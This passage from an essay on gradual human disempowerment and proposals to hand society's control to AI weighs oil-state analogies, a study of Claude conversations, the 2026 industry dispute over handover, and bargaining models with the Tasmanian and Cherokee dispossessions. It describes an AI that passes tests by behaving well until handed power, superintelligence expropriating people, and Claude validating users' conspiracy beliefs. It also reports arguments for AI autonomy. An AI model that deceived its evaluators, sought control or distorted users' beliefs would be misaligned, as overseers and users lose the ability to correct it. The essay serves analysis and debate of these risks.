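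Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in Haber and Menaldo's argument that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined became more democratic over time. Countries without oil moved toward democracy further and faster, so oil may still have held the oil states back.

Oil revenue did its damage once it went to governments, so a country where AI companies kept their profits would not be a rentier state in the same sense. Its government would still need taxes from its citizens. But the companies would be very rich and would not need the citizens, and oil states are little guide to what would happen next.

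Most of this research also asks whether dictatorships become democratic, rather than whether democracies decay. Ross (2013) wrote in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, agree that large oil wealth stabilises such regimes, but say there is still no consensus on whether a general political curse exists. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries between 1950 and 2010, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak.

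Norway is the best-known exception. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and an active press. It put the money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway may not be unique. According to Drago and Laine, *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic avoided the harm. Guyana made a huge discovery much more recently, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that oil had not fundamentally transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

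Norway's example is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI profits start to arrive, because it shows that a well-run democracy can receive a fortune without neglecting its people. But if oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue, most of the revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, courts and army. We therefore can't infer from Norway what a democracy would do if it needed hardly any of its people.

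Dictatorships differ from one another too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that attributes such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers like Oman's to build welfare states.

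So unrest can lead to generosity, contrary to what Duvenaud expects. Drago and Laine do not think the threat of unrest will protect people from the effects of AI, because rulers with better surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt, and a ruler who gives way to a threat can always go back to repression. They therefore expect dictatorships with such AI to succumb to the curse, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

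### What conversations with Claude show

Oil states are an indirect comparison, but some researchers have looked for disempowerment in how people use AI now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study defines people as disempowered in a situation if they believe false things about it, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. One conversation rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the person. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95%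 of the time.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed that the user was the target of an elaborate conspiracy. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

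The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell Claude.

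In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, though Claude might have changed or different people might have started giving ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This is a small example of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a company that trained its models to earn such ratings could unintentionally make them more harmful. In another test, however, scores from one of the models that Anthropic uses to rate answers during training did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

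The study provides very little evidence about whether people are losing influence over society. Its definition allows even a prisoner to be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values within it. A well-informed citizen whose vote no longer counted would score perfectly, while a president who let a chatbot write every speech might score badly and still command an army. The data also come from single conversations with one company's product, so they cannot show what happened to the same people over the following months.

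Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If teams of people and AI do more work but express their members' values less faithfully, their success could pull the economy and culture away from what people want. Sharma and colleagues don't test whether this is happening. A good test would have to follow firms, parties or newspapers and see whose wishes their decisions reflected.

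### Voters, old institutions and honest advisers

People can still vote, and they can pass laws before they lose the power to enforce them. They could tax AI profits, forbid AI systems from owning property or require human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect most of them to be stopgaps. Each measure gives up some of the benefits of AI, and the more it gives up, the harder companies will try to get round it. Countries that reject the measures may also grow richer and stronger than those that adopt them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi endorses the argument and says he knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible.

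Duvenaud doubts that voters will get the chance. Every politician may promise to protect jobs, but competition will leave them without workable policies, and governments seldom let voters decide matters they consider vital. No country held a referendum before building nuclear weapons, for example. Voters have stopped other powerful technologies, however. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. Austria could get its electricity elsewhere, but voters would find it much harder to refuse AI if that meant falling far behind other countries. Early laws would therefore work better if many countries passed them together.

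Institutions can also outlive the need that created them. Kulveit and colleagues trace part of the growth of political rights to the need for large, motivated armies. Yet Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from young men afterwards. Rights can survive because people are used to them and believe in them, and because any politician who tried to remove them would lose the next election. This is evidence against the idea that rights disappear as soon as their original purpose does. But both countries still needed young men as workers and taxpayers, so only one of several needs had ended.

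Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with little freedom to act. The British monarchy has outlived its purpose but kept its palaces and ceremonies. Laws still need royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Voters might likewise keep the ballot for centuries, and be treated with great respect, while the real decisions were made elsewhere.

A more hopeful reply is that AI systems, if they truly served their users, could notice that people were losing influence, explain how, and suggest responses. The 80,000 Hours profile lists this among the main reasons to think the problem might solve itself. Duvenaud calls it the biggest reason for hope but sees two obstacles. The first is that good advice does not make people act together. Many Europeans could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to protect themselves helped to bring it about. The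 second is that governments might forbid AI systems from helping citizens to organise against them, while keeping fully obedient systems for themselves.

Neither obstacle is certain to matter. AI could make agreements between countries easier to check and enforce, which would help with the coordination problems that good advice leaves unsolved. Duvenaud accepts this, but worries that the help may come too late. People have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating, and they may get much better tools for coordinating only when they have very little influence left.

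The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the idea of uninterrupted technological progress. But progress only has to continue until AI can replace people in most of the jobs that companies and governments now need them for, because stopping after that would not make people necessary again. A long pause before then, whether by law or because progress stalled, would give institutions time to adapt while they still needed people.

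## Whether to hand over control on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence without anyone choosing it, but some writers think people should choose to give it up. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo calls the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley, published *Against Against Handover*. The essay defends handover, which means deliberately giving AI the final say over the direction of society. He argues that government is a service, and that people may automate a service if a machine does it better.

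The argument has force because bad government kills people. If an official takes three years to approve a drug that an AI system would have correctly approved in a week, the patients who die waiting gain nothing from the official being human. Supporters of handing decisions to AI also point to self-driving cars, according to the Axios news article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all.

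A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, whereas a government decides which services to provide and who pays for them. Accident figures can show that a machine drives better than a person, but no such figure can show that a town should spend its money on its schools instead of its old people. Customers can also leave a bad supplier, while people who had handed over the army, the police and the courts might have no way to take them back.

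### Five kinds of handover

Alexander describes five arrangements, ordered from the most human say to the least. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, lists them in that order: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

Several of the names are allusions. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997. An AI in that role would presumably let people govern themselves until they broke some founding principle. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. People might be freer under an AI night watchman than under an AI president, since the watchman would leave most things alone. But voters can replace a president at the next election. If nobody could dismiss the watchman, people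 would be free in their own affairs but no longer have the final say, much like the woman in the care home if her director were kind.

The arrangement called God hands over the most control, and Teslo reads Alexander as favouring it. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the right aims, Alexander would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

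The decision to hand over control depends almost entirely on that condition, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish it. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that an AI is benevolent and wants to be 99% sure before handing over. If a benevolent AI passes every test and a bad one has an even chance of failing each time, four passes in a row are enough. But if any bad AI would recognise the tests and behave well until the handover, it would pass them all too, and the developer would still be only 90% sure after a thousand passes.

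Matthew Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defends a milder proposal, peaceful disempowerment, in which no AI becomes ruler and people's share of power shrinks only as AI systems come to own more and make more decisions. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, keeping all the power in human hands also harms them, which the service argument leaves out. Barnett's version depends on a great many AI systems continuing to respect the rights of people who are steadily less able to defend those rights, though it doesn't require anyone to certify a single AI as good enough to rule.

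### A transfer delayed until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan that ends in handover, and Teslo calls it the most concrete account of the idea. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it as a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do. They had earlier predicted that the current race between companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

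In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two sides also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", a computing version of nuclear deterrence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, say people would spend the decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

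People would be well off while they waited. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and a payment to every citizen raises the average person's wealth by about as much.

The delay is partly meant to settle who hands over control. The AI Futures Project argues that if one company built aligned superintelligence first, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AI systems would offer this group various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world. If such a group handed control to the AI, that would be a coup, even if the AI were benevolent. The same decision would be far easier to defend if dozens of companies in several countries had checked the systems for ten years.

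Under the plan, people would still give up control in the end. Its roadmap for alignment includes a phase called "handoff". One of the plan's writers has said that people should mostly be handing off to AI systems by the time of the scenario's epilogue, because these systems might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The writer concedes that making them this competent may be very difficult and might not happen by default.

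A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more immediate difficulty. Politicians who came to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous might seize private companies instead of negotiating with them, since the United States has the legal powers and precedents to do so. That would put the technology in fewer hands, which the plan is supposed to prevent.

### Self-rule and consent

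Most objections to handover do not depend on AI governing badly. Even if AI ruled wisely and kept people well fed, they would still be under its rule. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean once AI had the final say, or at what point most of humanity would have consented.

Consent by referendum seems possible for a handover of control that each generation could cancel, but very doubtful for a permanent one. Suppose 70% of voters chose to hand over control for good. The other 30% would have lost, as minorities in elections do, but they could never try to reverse the result, and neither could anyone born later. People are also born under constitutions they never agreed to, but most constitutions can be changed, so people who dislike theirs can work to change it.

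Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects even a perfectly well-meaning AI ruler and wants his refusal ("I do not consent") on record. He holds that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control, so humanity has no single will for an AI to carry out, and no settlement can let every side win. The losers may win later if the struggle continues, but a permanent peace would make their loss permanent, and Zhou thinks they would be right to reject it.

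This is a strong argument against the arrangement called God and a weaker one against the other four. Courts also produce losers, but most people accept them because wrong rulings can later be overturned. An AI parliament might keep open the contest Zhou wants to protect if its members disagreed and people could later reverse its laws. Alexander's argument also doesn't require perfect alignment, which Zhou claims is impossible. It requires only that AI do better than human governments, which are nowhere near perfectly aligned with their citizens.

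Zhou also objects to people letting AI write for them, which is already happening. He describes sitting through a presentation in which Claude had obviously written every slide, and recognising the same voice in emails from people with serious credentials. He has spent years making his own style distinctive, and Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him from ten or twelve messages. Nobody forced the presenter to use Claude, and Zhou worries that people will choose to hand their thinking over to AI long before anyone asks them to let it govern.

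### How sensible deference can remove control

Thomas Smith made a related argument in 2026 that many individually sensible acts of deference can together destroy the judgment on which human control depends, even without bad AI or foolish people.

Suppose an AI system gets 99% of a ministry's yes-or-no decisions right, the officials get 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 decisions they will disagree 1,080 times, and the AI will be right in 990 of those cases. An official who knows only that the AI disagrees should defer to it every time. The disagreements are still useful, because they include 90 of the AI's 100 mistakes. Someone who investigated all of them would find that the AI was wrong in one case out of 12.

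Now suppose the officials get used to deferring and stop working through the cases themselves, and after some years they are right only 60% of the time. They disagree with the AI in 4,020 cases, and the AI is wrong in only 60 of those, or one in 67. Checking the disagreements takes almost four times as much work as before and catches fewer mistakes, so the ministry has a good reason to stop. Although each official was right to defer, the ministry can no longer tell whether it should rely on the AI.

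A ministry could prevent this by making officials decide some cases before they see the AI's answer, much as airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators. But this takes time, and a government in a hurry to match its rivals might drop it. People have also lost many skills without losing control of anything important. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, but they don't need to, because they can still see whether they have arrived. Losing a skill is dangerous when people need it to decide whether to keep deferring to the AI, as ministers would need to be able to judge a budget to decide whether to take budgeting back.

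### Dean Ball against inevitability

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, thinks many people in the industry support handover only because they see no alternative. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he adapted from a Harvard lecture, is named after this attitude and presents his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's. He told the audience that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good, according to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

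The employee Teslo met fits this description, since he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. Such a belief can help make itself true. If every engineer at a company thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway, none of them has a reason to refuse, and the company builds it. Teslo later told the *New York Times* that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*).

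But an outcome that feels inevitable isn't necessarily avoidable, so Ball also needs evidence. He points to the labour market. Five or ten years ago, he said, people who hold the silent consensus would have predicted that AI as capable as today's would cause much more unemployment than it has. This is a fair point against anyone who expected people to lose their jobs as soon as machines could do them, but it is weaker evidence about the long run. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so the first years would have seemed just as reassuring to a worker in that economy.

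Ball argues that the industry has plenty of plans for technology but lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". His alternative is for people to keep directing companies and governments and to use AI to expand what they can do themselves. In the lecture he told students to question the world with new energy and described the result as "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". He also expects governments to write much of the law on advanced AI during emergencies, which is a reason to decide beforehand which institutions they want.

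OpenAI has published principles that show what such a vision might require. Under these principles, individuals should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means some loss of security and economic growth, and should be held responsible for any misuse. A small class of serious risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. The law should, where possible, strengthen individuals and small organisations and avoid centralising power. Human political, social and economic institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs".

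A city council that followed these principles might let every resident use AI to study a planning application and argue against it, while elected councillors still made the decision. Decisions would be slower, and sometimes worse, than if an AI made them. The principles openly accept these drawbacks, which makes them more serious than a promise that people can keep control without giving anything up. But a company or country that let AI decide could pull ahead of those that didn't.

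Ball admits that he could be wrong about this. He told the Harvard audience that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". This admission is useful because people can check whether AI-run companies are winning in market after market. If they were, Ball's case for human primacy would need a different foundation.

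### The dispute of November 2026

A week after Ball's essay appeared, AI companies began quarrelling publicly over the subject. On 25 November Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees, who expected people to hand authority safely to superintelligent AI instead of struggling to keep it, and thought this would often be right. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not describe company policy. A spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often publicly advocated human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

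Mills also listed statements by Amodei himself. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He told CBS that month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He has also imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to the people in them. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has also said there will be "many cases where we do want to ...", even where people make worse decisions.

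The article's most quotable evidence was a slide from an old Anthropic presentation that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide became public through a lawsuit. Mowshowitz dates it to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval, and notes that these were not Amodei's words.

Amodei replied the same day that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern, but takes a more mixed view of letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more autonomy would often save lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

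Two of Anthropic's rivals had spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills presented both statements as rebukes to the view found inside Anthropic. That interpretation may well be right, but neither man mentions the company in the quoted words.

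Ten days later, Williams wrote that he did not believe Amodei's denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei. He found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

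Amodei's distinction between governing and doing particular jobs is sensible, and most of the remarks that Mills collected fall on the permitted side of it. The passage about distributing resources does not, since deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But Amodei offered it as one possibility and added that the AI systems' judgments could derive from human values, so it is weak evidence that he wants AI to rule. The distinction is also hard to apply. A government might hand tasks to AI one at a time, starting with tax assessments, then benefit claims, then the budget forecast. Smith's argument suggests that it could end up unable to govern without ever deciding to stop governing.

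Support for handover is more common among people who work on AI than elsewhere. Williams relays an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it, with a higher share inside the AI companies, and says that the general public strongly dislikes it. The 30–40% figure is one observer's impression of a small community. A poll of the public would have to specify the kind of handover, because the same person might welcome an AI that prevents wars and refuse one that sets taxes. Some politicians evidently expect opposition to be popular. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave people dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

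### Is there a third option?

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies sincerely reject handover but have no plan that avoids it. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as doomed. He thinks every other proposal he has seen either involves something worse or would quickly fail.

The clearest rival proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published on 30 November. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Whether this is a third option depends on where the limit is set. A limit that stops AI from outperforming the best people at almost every mental task would amount to a ban on superintelligence. Under a looser limit, people would be trying to control systems that can out-plan and out-argue them,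 and the limit would only affect the size of that advantage.

A limit must also hold for a long time. Suppose ten developers could break it, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that the limit lasts 50 years is under 1%. If each developer's yearly chance is 0.01%, the limit has a 95% chance of lasting that long. Enforcement would have to be very reliable, and the temptation to cheat would be strong. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz says that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations of every kind end up speeding up AI's arrival and giving more of themselves to it.

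A treaty banning superintelligence would also have to survive decades of temptation, however, and anyone who broke it would gain just as much. A ban may be somewhat more stable, since it could stop development well short of the danger and leave time to catch violators. But it has the same weakness to a lesser degree, so instability alone cannot justify rejecting every third option while keeping the ban.

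The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to keep people in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI, with well-behaved systems staying ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz says the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or impose one. Another possibility is to raise people's own abilities. Mills notes that Elon Musk, who expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", has backed technology to connect human brains to computers. For this approach to work, brains would have to improve about as fast as software, which seems unlikely for long.

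People could also hand over one narrow power and keep the rest. An AI that did nothing except stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI could enforce a limit that treaties could not. It would have to be stronger than everything it policed. If people could switch it off, any government that wanted to cheat could do so too. If they couldn't, the handover would be permanent, even though it was small. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore right about the plans that now exist, because each either lacks a way to enforce its limits or enforces them by giving some AI final authority. No one has shown that the claim holds for every possible plan, and he says it would be very good if someone came up with a better one.

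Governments could meanwhile find out how far a handover has already gone. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research wants AI companies to tell governments how much of their own AI development they have automated.

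## Whether much stronger parties keep rules that protect weaker ones

People who had lost control over AI, whether deliberately or gradually, would live under rules that more capable systems chose to keep. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems may well need laws among themselves and still leave people out of them, as people leave out animals. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens isn't considered a thief, and his neighbours still trade with him. When sailors took Mauritius from the dodo, Europeans didn't worry that their own property was less secure. Laws do protect pets and some wild places, but people passed them because they like animals, not because the animals bargained for them.

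The example of farmers and hens counts against the hope that property could be a focal point for both humans and AI systems. Every farmer can see the line between farmers and hens, so a farmer who takes hens' eggs gives his neighbours no reason to think he would rob them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a wide enough gap in ability would end bargaining. Two AI systems of similar strength have reason to make a deal, because each could hurt the other or offer it something. Humans could neither hurt nor offer anything to a system that thought so fast that people barely seemed to move. Bensinger and colleagues add that trade between unequal partners breaks down once the stronger one gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. Farmers fed and housed horses for thousands of years, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around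 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars took over their work.

Two AI systems might establish trust by inspecting each other's minds, or by jointly building a third AI that both trusted to look after their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could join in, because people could not design such an AI themselves or tell an honest design from a swindle if someone offered them one. People might therefore miss out on a deal even if they had something the AIs wanted.

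Unlike hens, which never had rights under the farmer's law, people will start out owning nearly everything. To exclude them, AI systems would have to stop recognising owners whom the law already covered. Several groups in history have been in roughly that position, and their cases are a better test than the comparison with hens.

### When a ruler respects rights

The political scientist Barry Weingast asked why officials who control the police and the army ever respect anyone's rights. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), he answers that they do so when it is in their own interest, which it is if citizens would act together to punish a violation. His *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) begins with a society of one ruler and two citizens.

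In this example, which uses invented numbers, the citizens Ann and Ben each have 8 when the ruler leaves them alone. The ruler tries to take 3 from Ann. A citizen who resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both resist. Each cell shows Ann's final amount first, then Ben's.

| | Ben resists | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann resists** | 7 / 7 | 4 / 8 |
| **Ann gives in** | 5 / 7 | 5 / 8 |

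Ben does better by staying out, whatever Ann does. A ruler can therefore get away with robbing one citizen at a time, and can share the takings with Ben to make sure he stays out.

Ben's choice changes if he may need Ann later. Suppose she will never help him again if he abandons her now, and that without her help the ruler will rob him in any given year with probability *p*. If a unit next year is worth 0.95 today, his expected future losses come to 57*p*. He loses 1 by resisting, so he does better to resist whenever *p* is above about 1.8%, which gives even a fairly safe citizen reason to defend his neighbour.

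Ann and Ben must also agree on what counts as robbery. If Ann calls a new tax theft and Ben thinks it fair, the ruler can collect it. A constitution helps both of them know when to act. Weingast's main example is England's Glorious Revolution. James II had relied on one party, the Tories, against the other, the Whigs, but then threatened the Tories as well. The two parties joined forces to drive him out in 1688, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things that no later king was allowed to do.

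If humanity were in Ann's place and an AI system in Ben's, and people could no longer help punish anyone, the AI would still lose 1 by defending people but would get no protection in return. It would therefore no longer have its main reason to defend them.

Ben might still worry about the precedent. If letting the robbery pass added a tenth of a percentage point to his yearly chance of being robbed, preventing it would be worth about 0.06 to him. That would not justify a fight in which he would lose 1, but it would justify a penalty that made him lose 0.05, such as refusing to lend to the robber. AI systems might therefore defend people if they could do so while losing little themselves. They could easily shun a small robber, but they could hardly shun one that supplied half their electricity. An AI system whose developers had trained it well enough to care about people for their own sake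 would not need to fear for itself to have a reason to defend them.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to societies without a government strong enough to enforce the law. Ordinary people can still punish offenders by refusing to deal with them, provided they share a standard for what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast predict that such a standard will hold only if it is, among other things, clear, stable, open and universal.

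The parties who enforce a rule may care only that it covers all of them, so they may accept an exception for humans even though the rule is then not universal. Citizens of classical Athens had busy courts and fairly secure property, and they also owned a great many slaves. They do not seem to have concluded from slavery that their own property was at risk.

### An AI that lives off human work

A strong party may also hold back because it wants the weaker one to keep producing. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. As long as governments can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys its zinc. Thompson then considers scenarios in which people are progressively weaker.

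If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their mines to a rival's territory. The AI takes less so that they will stay. If the AI has no rivals, or its rivals collude with it, people cannot leave, but the AI still does badly if it takes so much that they stop mining. It therefore taxes them. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it can take in each later year from people who have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets each year from a moderate tax. Taxing is better if the AI's discount factor *δ* satisfies

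*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose taking everything gives the AI 100 at once (*S*) and 10 in each later period (*s*), while taxing gives it 30 every period (*T*). The AI then taxes if its discount factor, *δ*, is at least 0.78. At 0.95, taxing is worth 600 in total and taking everything is worth 290. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, meaning that its *δ* is high, because it has no natural lifespan.

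This reasoning depends on *s* being smaller than *T*. Suppose the AI could work the mines itself after seizing them and get 40 a year. Seizure would then be worth 860, and greater patience would make it more attractive. Thompson replies in a footnote that people would have a comparative advantage in mining. But that advantage would protect the miners, like other workers, only while computing power was scarce.

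In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people can refuse to produce more than they need until the AI pays in advance. This strategy would work for songs or repairs, but it would not protect land, sunlight or minerals in the ground, which exist whether or not people work.

Even if Thompson is right, people would keep very little influence. Under a single dominant AI, the best they could hope for is a ruler who taxes them sensibly. Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to a slave-owner who feeds and educates slaves to get more out of them.

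### Tasmania

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible example of conquerors clearly gaining by taking everything from a people. According to the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line*, up to 15,000 Aboriginal people lived there in nine nations before colonisation, though other estimates are lower. Britain founded its first permanent settlement there in 1803. By 1830, disease and violence had killed most of the Aboriginal population, and about 23,500 colonists kept nearly a million sheep on land where Aboriginal people had hunted.

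The lieutenant-governor, George Arthur, at first brought captured Aboriginal fighters before the courts as criminals. In 1828 he declared martial law in the settled districts and called Aboriginal people open enemies, which left them with no legal protection there. Two years later he issued a proclamation in pictures that showed an Aboriginal man being hanged for spearing a colonist, and a colonist being hanged for shooting an Aboriginal man. In practice, the authorities hanged Aboriginal people for crimes that they seldom properly punished when whites committed them.

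In October 1830 more than 2,200 men set out in a line to sweep Aboriginal people from Tasmania's settled districts. The operation cost over £30,000, about half the colony's revenue that year, and records show only two people captured and two killed. But it frightened the remaining Aboriginal people, most of whom eventually surrendered. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died of disease and hunger within a few years. By 1847 only 40 were left. In the 2016 census, more than 23,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

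The colonists could have made deals with the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, but the National Museum of Australia names several Aboriginal leaders and describes how Arthur's agent, George Augustus Robinson, learned some of their languages and often negotiated surrenders with the help of Aboriginal intermediaries. However, the colonists wanted the land much more than anything its owners could do for them. The Aboriginal nations also had too few people to make the war unbearable, and no other power would punish Britain for what it did.

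The comparison with AI overstates the danger in one respect and understates it in another. Aboriginal Tasmanians met the colonists as strangers and had no hand in their laws, whereas AI systems are developing within human institutions. Assadi emphasizes this difference, and expects expropriation mainly if a powerful society of AI systems meets human society suddenly. But a superintelligence would be cleverer than the people it dispossessed, which the colonists were not, and its campaign would probably not cost half its yearly income, as theirs did.

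### The Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee had much more of the protection Assadi hopes people would have. They had treaties with the United States, many had adopted American farming methods, and from 1828 they printed their own weekly newspaper. Then prospectors found gold on their land. On 28 May 1830 President Andrew Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act, which let him offer eastern tribes land in the west in exchange for their own.

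The Cherokee eventually won in court when the Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia had violated the Cherokee Nation's sovereign status. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*, President Andrew Jackson refused to enforce the decision. South Carolina was also threatening to declare federal tariffs void. According to Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia*, Jackson's incoming vice president, Martin Van Buren, arranged a compromise to avoid confronting Georgia at the same time. Georgia freed two missionaries it had imprisoned, but the Cherokee did not get their land back.

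In Weingast's terms, the federal government was in Ben's position. It had promised to protect the Cherokee and was strong enough to do so, but at the time it needed Georgia more than it needed the Cherokee.

The government also made removal look voluntary by negotiating with a minority of Cherokee who thought they would lose the land anyway and wanted the best terms they could get. On 29 December 1835 this group signed the Treaty of New Echota, which the Council on Foreign Relations says gave up all Cherokee lands for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Teach US History puts the group at 300 to 500 people out of more than 17,000. Some 16,000 Cherokee signed a petition against the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by one vote. The army then drove the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

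Divisions among the Cherokee helped the government, and so did the lack of any rival to it. In the eighteenth century the Cherokee could play European empires off against one another, but by 1830 they had no rival power to turn to. People in Thompson's model are in the same position once the AI systems collude.

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously and the wars with them grew worse. This may well be right, but the distrust spread among Native nations, while white landowners in Georgia kept trusting one another's deeds. Georgia even gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by public lottery, and the winners expected the courts to respect their titles. Removal therefore looks much more like the case of Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer than Assadi's case of Alaska, in which everyone else becomes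 afraid.

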